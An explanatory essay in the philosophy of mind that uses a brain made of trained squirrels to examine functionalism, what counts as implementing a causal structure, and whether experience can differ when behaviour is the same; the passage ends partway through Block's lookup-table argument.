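# The trained-squirrel brain: can implementation matter to experience when behaviour stays the same?

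## A brain made of trained squirrels, and the claims it tests

The squirrel brain is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind in which tiny trained squirrels replace the neurons in a human brain, each doing the job of one neuron. The squirrels affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons did, and the body they control walks, talks and winces just as before. The question is whether this system would have the same experiences as the original brain, different ones, or none.

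In a living person, the chemistry of the neurons, the pattern in which they affect one another and the resulting behaviour always occur together, so observing ordinary people cannot show on which of them experience depends. The squirrel-brain thought experiment separates them by keeping the pattern and the behaviour while changing what the parts are and how signals pass between them.

The case is a variant of older ones. The best known is Ned Block's, in which homunculi, or little people, run a body from inside its head. Block used it against the view that the right organisation is enough for a mind. Tom Cuda (1985) described a case closer to the squirrels, a pool of homunculi who know a great deal about neurophysiology, each with a tiny device that can read and change the state of a neuron. He was arguing against John Searle and anyone else who thinks the mind is physical but denies that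 organisation is enough. They deny it because it would imply that a brain simulator built out of water pipes is conscious. Cuda added that he was not arguing for functionalism itself. Philosophers have therefore used similar cases for opposite purposes, and the set-up alone favours neither side. Unlike Cuda's homunculi, each squirrel knows nothing about brains and has learned only one trick.

### How the squirrels do it

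Each squirrel stands in for a neuron and holds a flag. A raised flag means the neuron is firing, and a lowered flag means it is quiet. Each squirrel watches the squirrels that stand in for its neuron's inputs and follows a rule for when to raise or lower its own flag.

A squirrel S might watch three neighbours, P, Q and R, and raise its flag at the next moment if at least two of them have theirs up now. If P and Q have their flags up and R does not, S raises its flag. If Q then drops its flag and nothing else changes, only P's flag is still up, so S lowers its own a moment later. S's flag goes up after four of the eight possible combinations of its neighbours' flags: the three with exactly two flags up, and the one with all three up.

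P, Q and R may never all raise their flags together in the life of the squirrel brain, but it must still be true that S would have raised its flag if they had. The set-up includes such facts about what would have happened, which philosophers call counterfactuals. A squirrel that only performed a memorised sequence of flag movements would not be following the rule, even if the sequence happened to match what the neuron did that day.

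Some inputs affect a neuron more than others, and some make it less likely to fire. The rule can allow for this with weights. Suppose P counts for 2, Q for 1 and R for minus 2, and S raises its flag when the total reaches 1. If only P and R have their flags up, the total is 0 and S keeps its flag down, but if Q's flag is up too, the total is 1 and S raises its flag. The weights can also change with use, since a brain whose connections never changed could not learn. S might add a tenth of a point to P's weight each time P's flag goes up just before its own. The rule stays fixed, but S's response now depends on its past as well as on which flags are up.

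The squirrels at the edge of the colony have to exchange signals with the body's nerves. Michael Pelczar describes a way to do this in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. He imagines a brain in a vat and its body elsewhere, with a pair of wireless devices bridging each cut nerve so that the two communicate as before. He then replaces the brain with a different controller and keeps the devices on the body's side. Here the controller is the colony. When a sensory nerve in the finger fires, a lamp lights in front of one edge squirrel, which raises its flag. Other edge squirrels pull levers, and each lever fires a motor nerve. If the finger touches a hot pan, flags go up and down through the colony, levers move, and the hand jerks back, and a second later the mouth says "ow, that hurt".

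### What the case takes for granted

Nobody could build this brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, typically takes input from thousands of others, so each squirrel would have to watch thousands of flags at once. Squirrels can learn tricks, though. According to Mental Floss' *11 Bushy-Tailed Facts About Eastern Gray Squirrels*, a trainer used acorns to prepare live squirrels for one scene in Tim Burton's *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. Training and filming took about ten months.

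Speed is a worse problem than numbers. A neuron's electrical pulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, while an animal needs about a fifth of a second to see a signal and respond. If each squirrel takes that long over a step that a neuron completes in a single pulse, the colony runs two hundred times too slowly. One second of the brain's activity would then take more than three minutes, too long to move a hand away from a flame before it burned. In *Thought Experiment / Consciousness & Awareness*, a forum thread about a brain acted out in a classroom, one participant put the slowdown in the billions and asked how strict the timing has to be. The basic squirrel case avoids this question by stipulating that the squirrels are as fast as neurons. Anyone who finds this implausible can imagine the body and its surroundings slowed by the same factor as the brain, which preserves the order and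 relative timing of events.

A more serious worry is that the squirrels' rule is too simple. *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* points out that real neurons do far more than add up inputs. For instance, they also influence one another through the brain's electric field, an effect known as ephaptic coupling. It considers two replies, that the extra complexity is irrelevant and that good enough technology could copy it to any level of detail, and accepts neither. For the squirrels, the objection means at least that flags and weights oversimplify what neurons do. If the electric field helps determine when a neuron fires, the squirrel's rule must include the field, and the squirrel must keep track of neurons that have no direct connection with its own. We can stipulate that it does, but each addition makes it harder to picture what we are granting.

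The stipulation guarantees that behaviour stays the same. In *What Is a Mind?*, Arnold Zuboff replaces part of a brain with a gadget and stipulates that the gadget will affect the rest of the brain exactly as that part did. He says we know from this alone that the person will behave and speak as before. The same reasoning works for the whole colony, because the motor nerves receive the signals they would have received anyway. Zuboff adds that the person will also think as before, but here he relies on the pattern of activity that survives in the rest of the brain. No part of the brain remains in the squirrel case, so this conclusion does not automatically apply to it.

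A philosopher may also reject the stipulation outright. Pelczar attributes to Rosa Cao the view that only biological material can carry out the functions that minds require. On that view, a metal or silicon copy would not do everything that a brain does, and one could doubt on similar grounds that the squirrels would. Someone who argues this way accepts that the right organisation would be enough but denies that the squirrels would have it.

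### Experience, behaviour and causal structure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish three of the meanings of "consciousness" in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who wonders whether a dog is conscious may want to know whether it really understands things, whether it is aware of itself, or whether there is something it is like to be that dog when it howls at an empty house. Here, "experience" always has the last meaning. A system has an experience when there is something it is like, for that system, to be in its current state. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness, and they call the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the sting of a burn, qualia.

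A system's behaviour is its outputs for every possible history of inputs, including histories that never occur. Pelczar gives the example of an atheist who plays a believer on stage. The atheist may say and do exactly what a believer would on stage, but the two would answer differently if asked about God in the bar afterwards, because their dispositions differ. The squirrel brain has the same dispositions as the original.

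A system's causal structure is the pattern in which its parts affect one another, and it depends on the grain, the level of detail at which the system is divided into parts. The squirrel brain has the same causal structure as the brain it replaces at the grain of neurons, because one squirrel stands in for each neuron, with the same rule and the same connections. It doesn't have the same structure at the grain of molecules, since a squirrel contains many molecules that play no part in passing on the signal. This is a rough description, and the exact conditions under which two systems share a structure need more care.

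A brain's substrate is whatever carries out its functions, nerve cells in one case and squirrels in the other. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2024) describes the view that a system can be conscious whatever it is made of, as long as its parts stand in the right causal relations to each other and to its inputs and outputs. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), who opposes the view on biological grounds, traces its appeal partly to abstract arguments that causal roles are all that matter to a mind.

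### Versions of functionalism

Functionalism is the family of views on which causal roles determine mental states, whatever fills those roles. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily damage and to cause wincing, complaint and the wish for it to stop. Functionalist and related views differ over how much of a system's internal workings matter to its mental states, and Pelczar arranges them on a scale from liberal to conservative.

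Behaviourism, at the liberal end, is the view that anything with the behavioural dispositions of a creature with a mind has the same kind of mind, whatever mechanism sustains those dispositions. Input-output functionalism, one form of which is Pelczar's own view, concerns the brain's input surface (the neurons that take signals from the body) and its output surface (the neurons that send signals back to the body). On this view, if the states of the output surface depend on the earlier states of the input surface as yours do, the system has your mental states, however the two surfaces are wired together.

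Causal-role functionalism, which Pelczar calls mainstream functionalism, holds that a brain has a mind because of its detailed neuron-level processing throughout, including in the parts that don't connect directly to the body's nerves. On this view, a device with your dispositions but the wrong internal processing might have no mind. Pelczar puts organicism at the conservative end of the range of views. It holds that only a biological organism can have a mind like ours, even if something else runs through all the same steps.

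Computational functionalists hold that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience. Their view can differ from causal-role functionalism, although they look similar. In the online discussion *Shawn Mikula on Brain Preservation Protocols and Extensions*, commenters argued over Mikula's view that an ordinary computer imitating a brain does not reproduce the causal structure of the neurons. One side answered that any computer can simulate any other. That is true of what the machines compute, but the dispute is about whether it is also true of how their parts affect one another. The squirrel brain avoids this dispute because it has a separate working part for each neuron.

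Computational functionalists also disagree about how much detail of the brain a simulation must match. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* distinguishes a theoretical version of the view, about a simulation that is perfect down to the atoms, from a practical version, about a simulation at some coarser level, and argues against both. Only the practical version applies to the squirrels, because they copy neurons and ignore atoms.

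| View | What fixes the mental state | Verdict on the squirrel brain |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Behavioural dispositions | Same mental states as yours |
| Input-output functionalism | How the brain's outputs depend on its inputs | Same |
| Causal-role functionalism | The organisation of the whole brain, at the neuron grain | Same |
| Computational functionalism | The computation carried out | Same, if the neuron grain captures the computation |
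| Organicism | Biological processes in an organism | No mind like yours |

All the functionalists in the table give the same verdict on the squirrel brain, though for different reasons, so it is a good test of what they share but doesn't help much in choosing among them.

### The two claims

Two general claims are at stake.

- **Claim A:** any two systems with the same behaviour have the same mental states.
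- **Claim B:** any two systems with the same causal structure, at the grain of neurons, have the same mental states.

Behaviourists accept A, and so do input-output functionalists, at least for systems whose brains have matching surfaces. Causal-role functionalists reject A and accept B. In both claims, the structure includes the connection to the body, so the same pattern of flags, wired to the same nerves, moves the same muscles.

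Claim A implies claim B. As Pelczar notes, the organisation of a whole brain fixes the dispositions of the body it governs, so two systems with the same causal structure have the same behaviour. If the same behaviour guaranteed the same mind, the same causal structure would guarantee it too. Anything that refutes B therefore also refutes A.

By stipulation, the squirrel colony has the same causal structure as your brain at the level of neurons, and therefore behaves as you do. If its experiences differ from yours, B is false, and so is A. If its experiences are exactly the same as yours, neither claim follows, because both are about all systems and the colony is only one. It might share your experiences because of something that squirrels have and water pipes lack. Matching experiences also wouldn't help to decide between A and B, because the colony matches you in both structure and behaviour.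 Challenging A without challenging B requires a system that behaves like you but has a different causal structure.

In a post that Pelczar quotes, Block observed that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly through electrochemical signals, and he thought it foolish to suppose that this is unimportant. The squirrels signal to one another only with flags, and the electrochemical signals inside each squirrel serve its own seeing and moving. If the colony felt what you feel, then experience like yours would not require electrochemical signals between parts of the brain.

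Pelczar states his versions of functionalism as at least naturally necessary, meaning they hold in every situation the laws of nature allow. A counterexample therefore has to be possible under those laws, even if no one could ever afford to build it. The laws may rule out squirrels that react as fast as neurons. The slow colony, with its body and surroundings slowed to match, seems a safer counterexample because it requires only an enormous number of patient animals.

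"Mental states" covers beliefs and desires as well as experiences, and the claims could hold for some of these and fail for others. Pelczar identifies having a belief with having certain input-output properties, but he takes experience to be something further, which the laws of nature tie to those properties. A reader could accept that the colony believes the pan is hot and still doubt that it feels pain.

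Some people reject A without caring much about the substrate. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, another page of their supplement. They think that whatever makes humans valuable could exist in silicon, but they expect that one could in principle assemble a variant of a brain that does the same practical problem-solving as a human brain without feeling any of it. This falls short of denying A, because they also think feelings affect what people say. The feeling of a sneeze, for example, leads people to remark that sneezes feel weird, and a body that sneezed without a brain would never make that remark. A brain that solves the same problems as a human's need not talk about itself in the same way, so it may not match a human's behaviour in the full sense that A requires.

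The squirrel brain produces the same behaviour as the original brain. When asked whether it is conscious, the body says yes, just as the original person would. In *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle*, Yudkowsky uses such remarks to argue against the possibility of zombies, beings identical to us atom by atom but without consciousness. He argues that when you attend to your own awareness, you soon say that you are aware of being aware, so consciousness has effects that others can hear. If he is right, it would be strange for the experience to vanish while everything that leads up to the remark stays in place. But the squirrel brain is not an atom-by-atom copy, and a critic can say that something other than experience produces its words. Both sides predict that the body will say it is conscious, so its answer cannot settle whether it is.

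### Whether it feels, what it feels, and what the squirrels feel

"Would the squirrel brain be conscious?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the colony as a whole has any experience. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers describes critics who think that consciousness needs the right biochemistry, so a system without it would feel nothing, however it was organised. He calls this the absent qualia objection. If the critics are right about the squirrels, the colony feels no pain even when the hand jerks back from the pan and the mouth complains.

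Another question is whether the colony has the same experiences as the original brain. Chalmers reports that other critics accept that a well-organised machine could be conscious but suspect that its experiences would be unlike ours, which is the inverted qualia objection. Ripe tomatoes might look to the colony the way limes look to you, even though it calls them red and picks the ripe ones. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance rules out both a colony with no experiences and one with different experiences. According to the principle, any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious one has experiences of exactly the same kind, provided the organisation is fine-grained enough. Mogensen's formula about substrates is weaker, because it concerns only whether a system is conscious. Someone who thinks that the colony sees tomatoes as you see limes can accept that formula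 but must reject claim B.

A neuron presumably feels nothing, but a squirrel may well be hungry or bored. The colony could therefore contain billions of small experiences that the original brain did not, whether or not it also has one large experience of its own. The body's behaviour would not reveal them, because in this set-up no squirrel's mood is allowed to affect its flag. The extra experiences would not by themselves refute claim B, which is about the mental states of the system that has the structure. A squirrel's hunger belongs to the squirrel unless someone can show that it also becomes part of what the colony feels.

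## What it takes for two systems to have the same causal structure

Squirrels signal with flags and neurons with nerve impulses, so we need a mapping between the colony and the brain before we can say they have the same causal structure. Each squirrel corresponds to one neuron, a raised flag to firing, and a lowered flag to not firing. If we can choose the mapping freely enough, we might also match your brain to a heap of gravel, and claim B would then imply that the gravel has your mental states. Claim B therefore needs a theory of implementation that explains when a physical system really has a given abstract organisation and when someone has only interpreted it that way.

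### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The simplest abstract organisation is a finite-state automaton without inputs. It has a finite list of states and a table that gives the successor of each one. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) begins with a simple account of implementing one. There must be a mapping *f* from the system's physical states to the automaton's formal states such that, whenever the system is in a physical state *p*, this causes it to move to a physical state *q*, and the table gives *f(q)* as the successor of *f(p)*.

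Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that almost anything meets this condition. He concluded that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite automaton. For example, the system could be a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and the automaton could be one that alternates between two states, A and B. Chalmers sets out the proof as follows.

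1. Changing radiation and gravity from outside always affect the rock, so its total physical state, down to the last detail, is never the same twice.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals. Let s₁ be the set of all the total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. These sets don't overlap, because no total state recurs.
3. Define a physical state *a* as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and a physical state *b* as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
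4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock goes through *abababa* while the automaton goes through ABABABA.
5. The rock's being in *a* causes it to move to *b*, because someone who knew its state, the laws of nature and the conditions at its surface could work out that *b* would follow.

The same method works for any other automaton of this kind if we group the intervals differently. If running one of these automata were enough to have a mind, the rock would have that mind.

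John Searle similarly claimed, in less detail, that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation. Scheutz (1998) reports that the claim is true on an intuitive account of implementation, but that the proof depends on non-standard interpretations of theoretical terms.

Chalmers doesn't rely on the common first reaction that *a* and *b* are only arbitrary collections, not real states of the rock. That objection requires a line between natural and unnatural states, and the line must be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. Chalmers doubts that there is such a line.

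### Chalmers's reply, and how far Putnam's result survives it

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock matches the automaton only on one run. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state in neither *a* nor *b*. This is easy to miss in Putnam's argument for causation, because he assumes the conditions at the rock's surface during the next interval as well as the present one. The automaton's table may also contain transitions the run never uses, say from C to D. The mapping assigns no physical state to C, so it implies nothing about what the rock would have done in C. Chalmers therefore strengthens the definition to require that, for every transition in the table, if the system were in a state that maps to the first formal state, however it got there, it would move to one that maps to the second.

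This doesn't save the simple account. Suppose the rock contains a "clock", a part that runs through a sequence of distinct states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part with many possible settings that stays wherever it is put. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock and marks on the surface as the dial. Each setting of the dial gives a new series of clock states, and we can label one series after another until every formal state has a physical counterpart. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton, counterfactuals included. He attributes this to the automaton's simple structure, in which states follow one another in a line until they repeat.

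Adding inputs to the automaton rules out a clock that ignores its surroundings, because the next state then depends on what comes in. But it doesn't rule out a system that keeps a record of all its inputs. Each history of inputs leaves such a system in a different physical state, and we can label that state with whatever formal state the automaton would have reached. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine is given a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the prime-tester.

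Putnam had already concluded that if any system with the right inputs and outputs implements the automaton, functionalism implies behaviourism. Someone who rejects claim A could not then fall back on claim B, because systems with matching behaviour would almost automatically have matching structure.

### Three squirrels

Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA. Its state is a vector [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ] with one entry, or substate, for each component. Each component has a rule that determines its next substate from the current vector and any input. To implement the automaton, a physical system must divide into *n* parts, each in its own region of space, and the states of each part must map onto the substates of the corresponding component. The parts must also change state as the rules require, for every combination of substates.

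A small example has three squirrels, X, Y and Z. X raises its flag if Y or Z has its flag up. Y raises its flag if X and Z both have theirs up. Z copies X. There are eight possible states, each written as three digits in the order X, Y, Z, with 1 for up and 0 for down.

| Flags now | Flags next |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 100 |
| 010 | 100 |
| 011 | 100 |
| 100 | 001 |
| 101 | 111 |
| 110 | 101 |
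| 111 | 111 |

If only X's flag is up at the start, the colony goes from 100 to 001, back to 100, and so on for ever, like Putnam's automaton alternating between A and B. This run uses only two rows of the table, but the other six still describe what the squirrels would do in other states. For example, if a child lifts X's flag while Z's is up, the state becomes 101. Y sees two flags up and raises its own, and from then on all three flags stay up.

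If we treat the eight states as single items with no parts, a rock with a clock and a dial counts as having the same causal structure. The dial needs only five settings: one for the loop between 100 and 001, one for 110, 101 and 111, and one each for 000, 010 and 011.

The rock fails once each squirrel must correspond to its own part of the rock. We can pick three regions to stand for X, Y and Z, and use Putnam's method to decide which physical states count as "up" for each. X's region then counts as up in the states it had at 12:00 and 12:02, and Z's in the states it had at 12:01 and 12:03. For the row 101, we combine X's region as it was at 12:00 with Z's as it was at 12:01. The table requires Y's region to go up next, but it was never up on the actual run, so none of its states yet counts as "up". We can assign "up" to some unused physical state, but nothing in the other two regions would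 push Y's region into it. Squirrel Y does go up, because it is watching X and Z and has been trained to respond to them.

The three squirrels must satisfy 24 conditions, one for each squirrel in each row. A colony of 86 billion has two to the power of 86 billion rows, even before we allow for learning. If a squirrel's weights change with use, its substate must include its current weights as well as the position of its flag. A system as simple as a rock will not satisfy all these conditions by chance.

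Chalmers admits that his definition wrongly counts some absurd systems as implementations. In one such system, every component records the entire previous state of all the components. Every state then has a unique history, so Putnam's labelling works again. A three-component system of this kind would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps, so it couldn't exist in our universe for long. Chalmers still thinks it shouldn't count as an implementation, and suggests that each transition might need a uniform causal mechanism behind it, though he doesn't work out how to define one.

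The requirement that each component have its own region may also be too strict. Computers with virtual memory move data from place to place, so a component of the computation has no fixed address. But dropping the requirement reduces the CSA to an automaton without parts, because we could then define each "component" by an arbitrary pattern across the whole system. The squirrels avoid this difficulty because each occupies its own patch of ground.

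Some philosophers also doubt that facts about what would have happened can matter to experience. Chalmers mentions an elaborate construction by Tim Maudlin that supports this doubt, and Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* answers Chalmers directly. But if we ignore those facts, it is hard to see what would distinguish the colony from a film of it.

### The same at one grain, different at another

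The squirrel colony has the brain's causal structure if both implement the same CSA, with one component for each neuron. This assumes that a list of separate states, changing step by step, captures how neurons affect one another. Chalmers calls it plausible but not obvious that a CSA can capture the organisation on which the mind depends, which might be continuous or even impossible to compute.

Most physical systems implement many automata at once. If we describe the brain with one component for each molecule, we get a far larger CSA, which the squirrels, with their muscles and fur, don't implement. If we describe both systems only by whether there is any activity, they match, but so do many other things. So the claim that the squirrels have the same causal structure as the brain is incomplete unless it specifies a grain of description, which is why claim B has to specify one.

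The strength of claim B depends on the grain we choose. Two systems that match molecule by molecule also match neuron by neuron, as long as the molecules determine what the neurons do. Claim B at the neuron grain therefore implies claim B at the molecular grain, but not the other way round. Someone who thinks the squirrel brain feels nothing can still hold that an exact molecular copy of your brain would feel what you feel, since the squirrel brain isn't such a copy.

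Chalmers thinks implementation is still a matter of fact, because although we may choose which description to use, whether it fits the system doesn't depend on our opinion. Shagrir raises a different worry, that a system implementing several suitable automata at once might have more than one mind. Chalmers accepts something like this for a computer running two complex AI programs, and proposes that each mind belongs to a system paired with an automaton. This proposal is awkward when the two automata describe the same brain at two levels of detail, such as neurons and molecules, because a person with a headache seems to have only one headache, not one for each description.

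### What could make one grain the right one

One candidate is the grain whose description is causally closed, meaning that the next state at that grain depends only on the current state at that grain and the inputs. Suppose we record only how many of the three squirrels' flags are up. If two are up, the next number could be one (from 011), two (from 110) or three (from 101). This description isn't closed, because the next number also depends on which flags are up. The full table includes that information, so it is closed.

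*Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* uses this test against functionalists, arguing that the brain probably has no closed level between biophysics and behaviour, since details such as the paths of neurotransmitters affect how neurons fire. A commenter replied that strict closure is too much to ask. If a stray link between neurons made you think of the Red Army a few seconds after you thought of bananas, once every five years, a description of your brain that omitted the link would be wrong on those rare occasions but would still capture what makes you you. Another commenter suggested calling the weaker requirement "abstraction adequacy", which means capturing all the relevant features of the physical system.

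The author answered that random disturbance is harmless but systematic influence isn't. If fluctuations in brain temperature act only as noise, a simulation can use random numbers instead. If their detailed pattern guides the brain's processing, any description without the pattern leaves out part of the process. Which of these is true of brains is an empirical question that the squirrel case can't settle.

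Another problem with using closure to choose a grain is that it can rule out bad descriptions but still leave several good ones. The three squirrels show this too. Their eight states can be divided into "all flags down" and "at least one flag up". In the table, all down leads to all down, and every other state leads to one with at least one flag up. This two-state description is therefore also closed, yet a mark that stays put on a rock satisfies it.

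Another idea is to choose the simplest organisation that accounts for the behaviour and treat everything finer as implementation detail, much as a functionalist already treats the squirrels' fur. Chalmers points out that if mental properties depend on the simplest automaton sufficient for a system's behaviour, then all systems with the same behaviour have the same mental properties, and claim B again collapses into claim A. This follows from a standard theorem that any two finite-state automata with the same input-output dependencies implement a common, simpler one. Chalmers concludes that functionalists who want to avoid behaviourism must either deny that mental properties depend on the simplest automaton or reject finite-state automata as the basis of cognition.

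The defender of claim B at the neuron grain therefore needs a reason why the wiring between neurons matters even where behaviour doesn't depend on it, and that reason mustn't apply equally to the chemistry inside them. She can't dismiss the chemistry on the grounds that it makes no difference to behaviour, because she would then have to dismiss the wiring too.

### Shiller's case for integrity

Even with the right grain, we still need to explain how a system meets the conditions. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, describes an organisation as a set of claims with blank labels, such as "if part A is in state X and part B is in state Y, then part A will move to state U". A carving is a scheme for dividing a physical system into parts and deciding which states they are in. On Shiller's Satisfaction Account, a system implements the organisation under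 a carving if we can fill in the labels so that every claim is true. A liberal version of the account allows any carving, while a canonical version allows only one special carving. Integrated information theory, for example, has its own rule for picking one.

Shiller thinks the liberal version lets in too much, and he tests it on imaginary systems. Block's case of a population that acts out a brain by radio, one person per neuron, is the nearest to the squirrels. Others are stranger:

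- A publisher brings out an atlas every year recording the state of every neuron in a brain. The editors work out each new edition from a library copy of the last one, so the ink on the shelves goes through the brain's states over the decades.
- A wall holds a frozen brain for every possible brain state, and a computer moves an arrow from one to the next in the order a living brain would follow.
- A grid of numbered mirrors faces another mirror, so that each reflection contains the whole history of the grid. Because no pattern repeats, someone can label the patterns to match any deterministic organisation with few enough parts.
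- A processor stores the whole state of a brain as one enormous number and looks up the next number in a table.

He thinks it plausible that none of these would be conscious. He thinks they lack integrity, which requires that the material that determines what a part is, and what state it is in, cohere apart from the role it plays. He sketches several constraints that might express this. The material for one part shouldn't overlap with the material for another (separateness) or depend on the states of other parts (independence). The same material should play a part over time (continuity), and which material that is should be settled while it plays the part (discussed under "detachment"). The parts should also bring about the changes themselves, rather than be altered by something else (causal integration).

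Squirrels that do other things between signals make a good test, because we can vary what they do then without changing any row of the table.

| How the squirrels work | Constraint at risk |
|---|---|
| Each keeps one post for life and eats nuts between signals | None of these |
| They work in shifts, so a post changes hands | Continuity |
| Whichever squirrel is free takes the next signal | Continuity, independence and detachment |
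| One squirrel keeps the flags and weights for two neurons | Separateness |
| One fast squirrel runs round and moves everyone's flags | Causal integration, and separateness too |

A squirrel can therefore eat nuts between signals without changing the causal structure, provided it responds to the next signal in time. Neurons also do other things between pulses, such as repairing themselves and taking in nutrients. A problem arises if any free squirrel may take the next signal, because then no particular squirrel corresponds to a given neuron, and only the rota connects what that neuron does at one moment to what it does at the next.

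Even for the dedicated colony, the answer depends on how we divide it into parts. If the parts are the flags alone, the colony seems to lack causal integration, because the flags are inert pieces of cloth that the squirrels move. If each part is a squirrel together with its flag, it is as active as a neuron. A similar problem arises if we add that the material making up each part should be connected. A single squirrel meets this constraint, but if the relevant part is a circuit of thousands of neurons, the corresponding squirrels do not, because they sit apart on the grass. Shiller objects to the radio population on these grounds, though he notes that the human brain might fail the same test.

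It is hard to say why having squirrels work in shifts should make a difference to experience. Shiller's best support is an imaginary machine that takes in a frozen brain, dismantles it and builds a new frozen brain, from new atoms, in the state the old one would have reached next. His intuition is that this series of brains would not be conscious, partly because each is made of different material. But he acknowledges that the matter in an ordinary neuron also changes, though gradually. A squirrel colony that replaced one animal a week would be more like a living brain than like the machine, and Shiller doesn't say how fast replacement would have to be before consciousness started to be lost.

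Shiller acknowledges that there is little evidence. We know by introspection that we are conscious, so we can rule out any constraint that human brains break, but introspection doesn't help us choose among the constraints they satisfy. Asking the squirrels' body doesn't help either, because its answers never change. Shiller calls the case from integrity alone for each constraint "somewhat weak" and says that his focus on integrity rests on an impression rather than an argument. Still, the examples show that a functionalist can care about some details of implementation.

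### Enbrainment and intrinsic computation

Shiller (2026) later developed the idea of dedicated parts into a measure in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*. A system is enbrained to the degree that specific pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its algorithm. The same pieces must do the same jobs from moment to moment, no piece may do many radically different jobs, and each piece must work only for this system. Ordinary computers score badly because they use the same processors and memory for almost everything. The dedicated squirrel colony scores very well, but its score falls if the squirrels also work for a second colony, even if they never miss a signal in the first. Shiller also considers a human version, in which a project uses sleeping volunteers' idle brain circuits for an outside computation, and finds it hard to say whether the volunteers, or some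 larger mind, would have experiences as a result.

Shiller suggests that enbrainment may help against Putnam's rock, since dedicated parts are harder to invent by relabelling than arbitrary collections of states. But enbrainment comes in degrees, and he doesn't say how much a mind needs. The degree also depends on how we divide up a system's functions. By his own account, human brains are only partly enbrained. Neuroscientists link the cingulate cortex to emotion, memory, attention and several other functions, and it isn't even settled that brains carry out algorithms. A squirrel colony with one job per animal might be more enbrained than the brain it copies. If a system's claim to experience grew in proportion to its enbrainment, the colony would have a better claim than we do. Few people would accept that, and Shiller does not claim that enbrainment matters in this way.

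Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to remove the observer from the account. They hold that if experience is computational, the computation must belong to the system itself. The states in the mapping must be distinctions that make a causal difference within the system, and the relations between them must show up when someone disturbs the system. They call this intrinsic realisation. On their view, a system can implement a computation without intrinsically realising it if the states exist only in an observer's code.

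Their earlier attempt counted two states *x* and *y* as the same if a system would give the same output from either one after any possible input history. In symbols, *b*ₓ(*w*) = *b*ᵧ(*w*) for every *w*, where *b*ₓ(*w*) is the output of a system that starts in state *x* and then receives the input history *w*. Once the inputs and outputs are fixed, an observer has nothing left to choose. In the case of the three squirrels, suppose there are no inputs and only Z's flag is visible from outside. Z's flag goes up, down, up, down for ever whether the squirrels start in 001 or 011, so these two states count as one. The states 101 and 111 also merge, because Z's flag stays up after both. This reduces the eight states to six by ignoring the position of Y's flag wherever it makes no difference to what Z will do.

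Kanai and Ma think this loses too much, because any two systems with the same complete behaviour count as the same, including a brain and a giant lookup table. Their revised account therefore also covers what happens inside. It specifies how every admissible intervention, internal or external, would change every admissible reading. For example, lowering Z's flag by hand makes the states 001 and 011 distinguishable again. 001 becomes 000, and all three flags stay down for good, while 011 becomes 010, and X's flag goes up at the next step. If experience depends only on this kind of structure, any system that realises the structure has the same experience, whatever its parts are.

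Kanai and Ma present their result as conditional, and they leave it to theories of consciousness to say which interventions and readings are admissible. This raises the problem of grain again in another form. Raising a flag in the colony has effects that spread in the same way as those of making the matching neuron fire. But cooling both systems by ten degrees slows the neurons, while the squirrels fluff up their fur to keep warm and carry on as before. Whether the colony has the same causal structure as the brain therefore depends on whether cooling is an admissible intervention, and a critic of the squirrel brain can accept everything Kanai and Ma say about structure and still insist that cooling is admissible.

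## The same behaviour from a different causal structure

The squirrel colony can't test claim A on its own, because it copies the brain's wiring as well as its behaviour. For that we have to rearrange the squirrels so that the causal structure inside changes while the body keeps saying and doing the same things. They could look up every response in an enormous table, or stand in a chain along which signals only pass forwards. Or a single squirrel could keep a ledger of all the neurons' states and work out each new state.

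### Squirrels who look up the answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible answers to any typed message. He imagines a machine for passing an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists them and keeps those in which one party's replies all make sense. The team might choose the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give, so that the machine has a consistent personality.

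The machine itself does very little. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation, B. If the judge then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

Squirrels could run a table like this for a whole body. One squirrel keeps a record of which lamps have lit so far, another fetches the card for that history, and a third pulls the levers listed on it. The card for a quiet morning followed by a hot pan lists the levers for jerking back the hand and saying "ow". Block thinks the table could be finite even though real senses respond to continuous quantities, because a fine enough set of discrete steps could stand in for them. He imagines Martians whose eyes send grids of black and white dots to the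 brain. Such eyes can send only a finite number of pictures in a finite time, but we wouldn't call the Martians unintelligent for having them.

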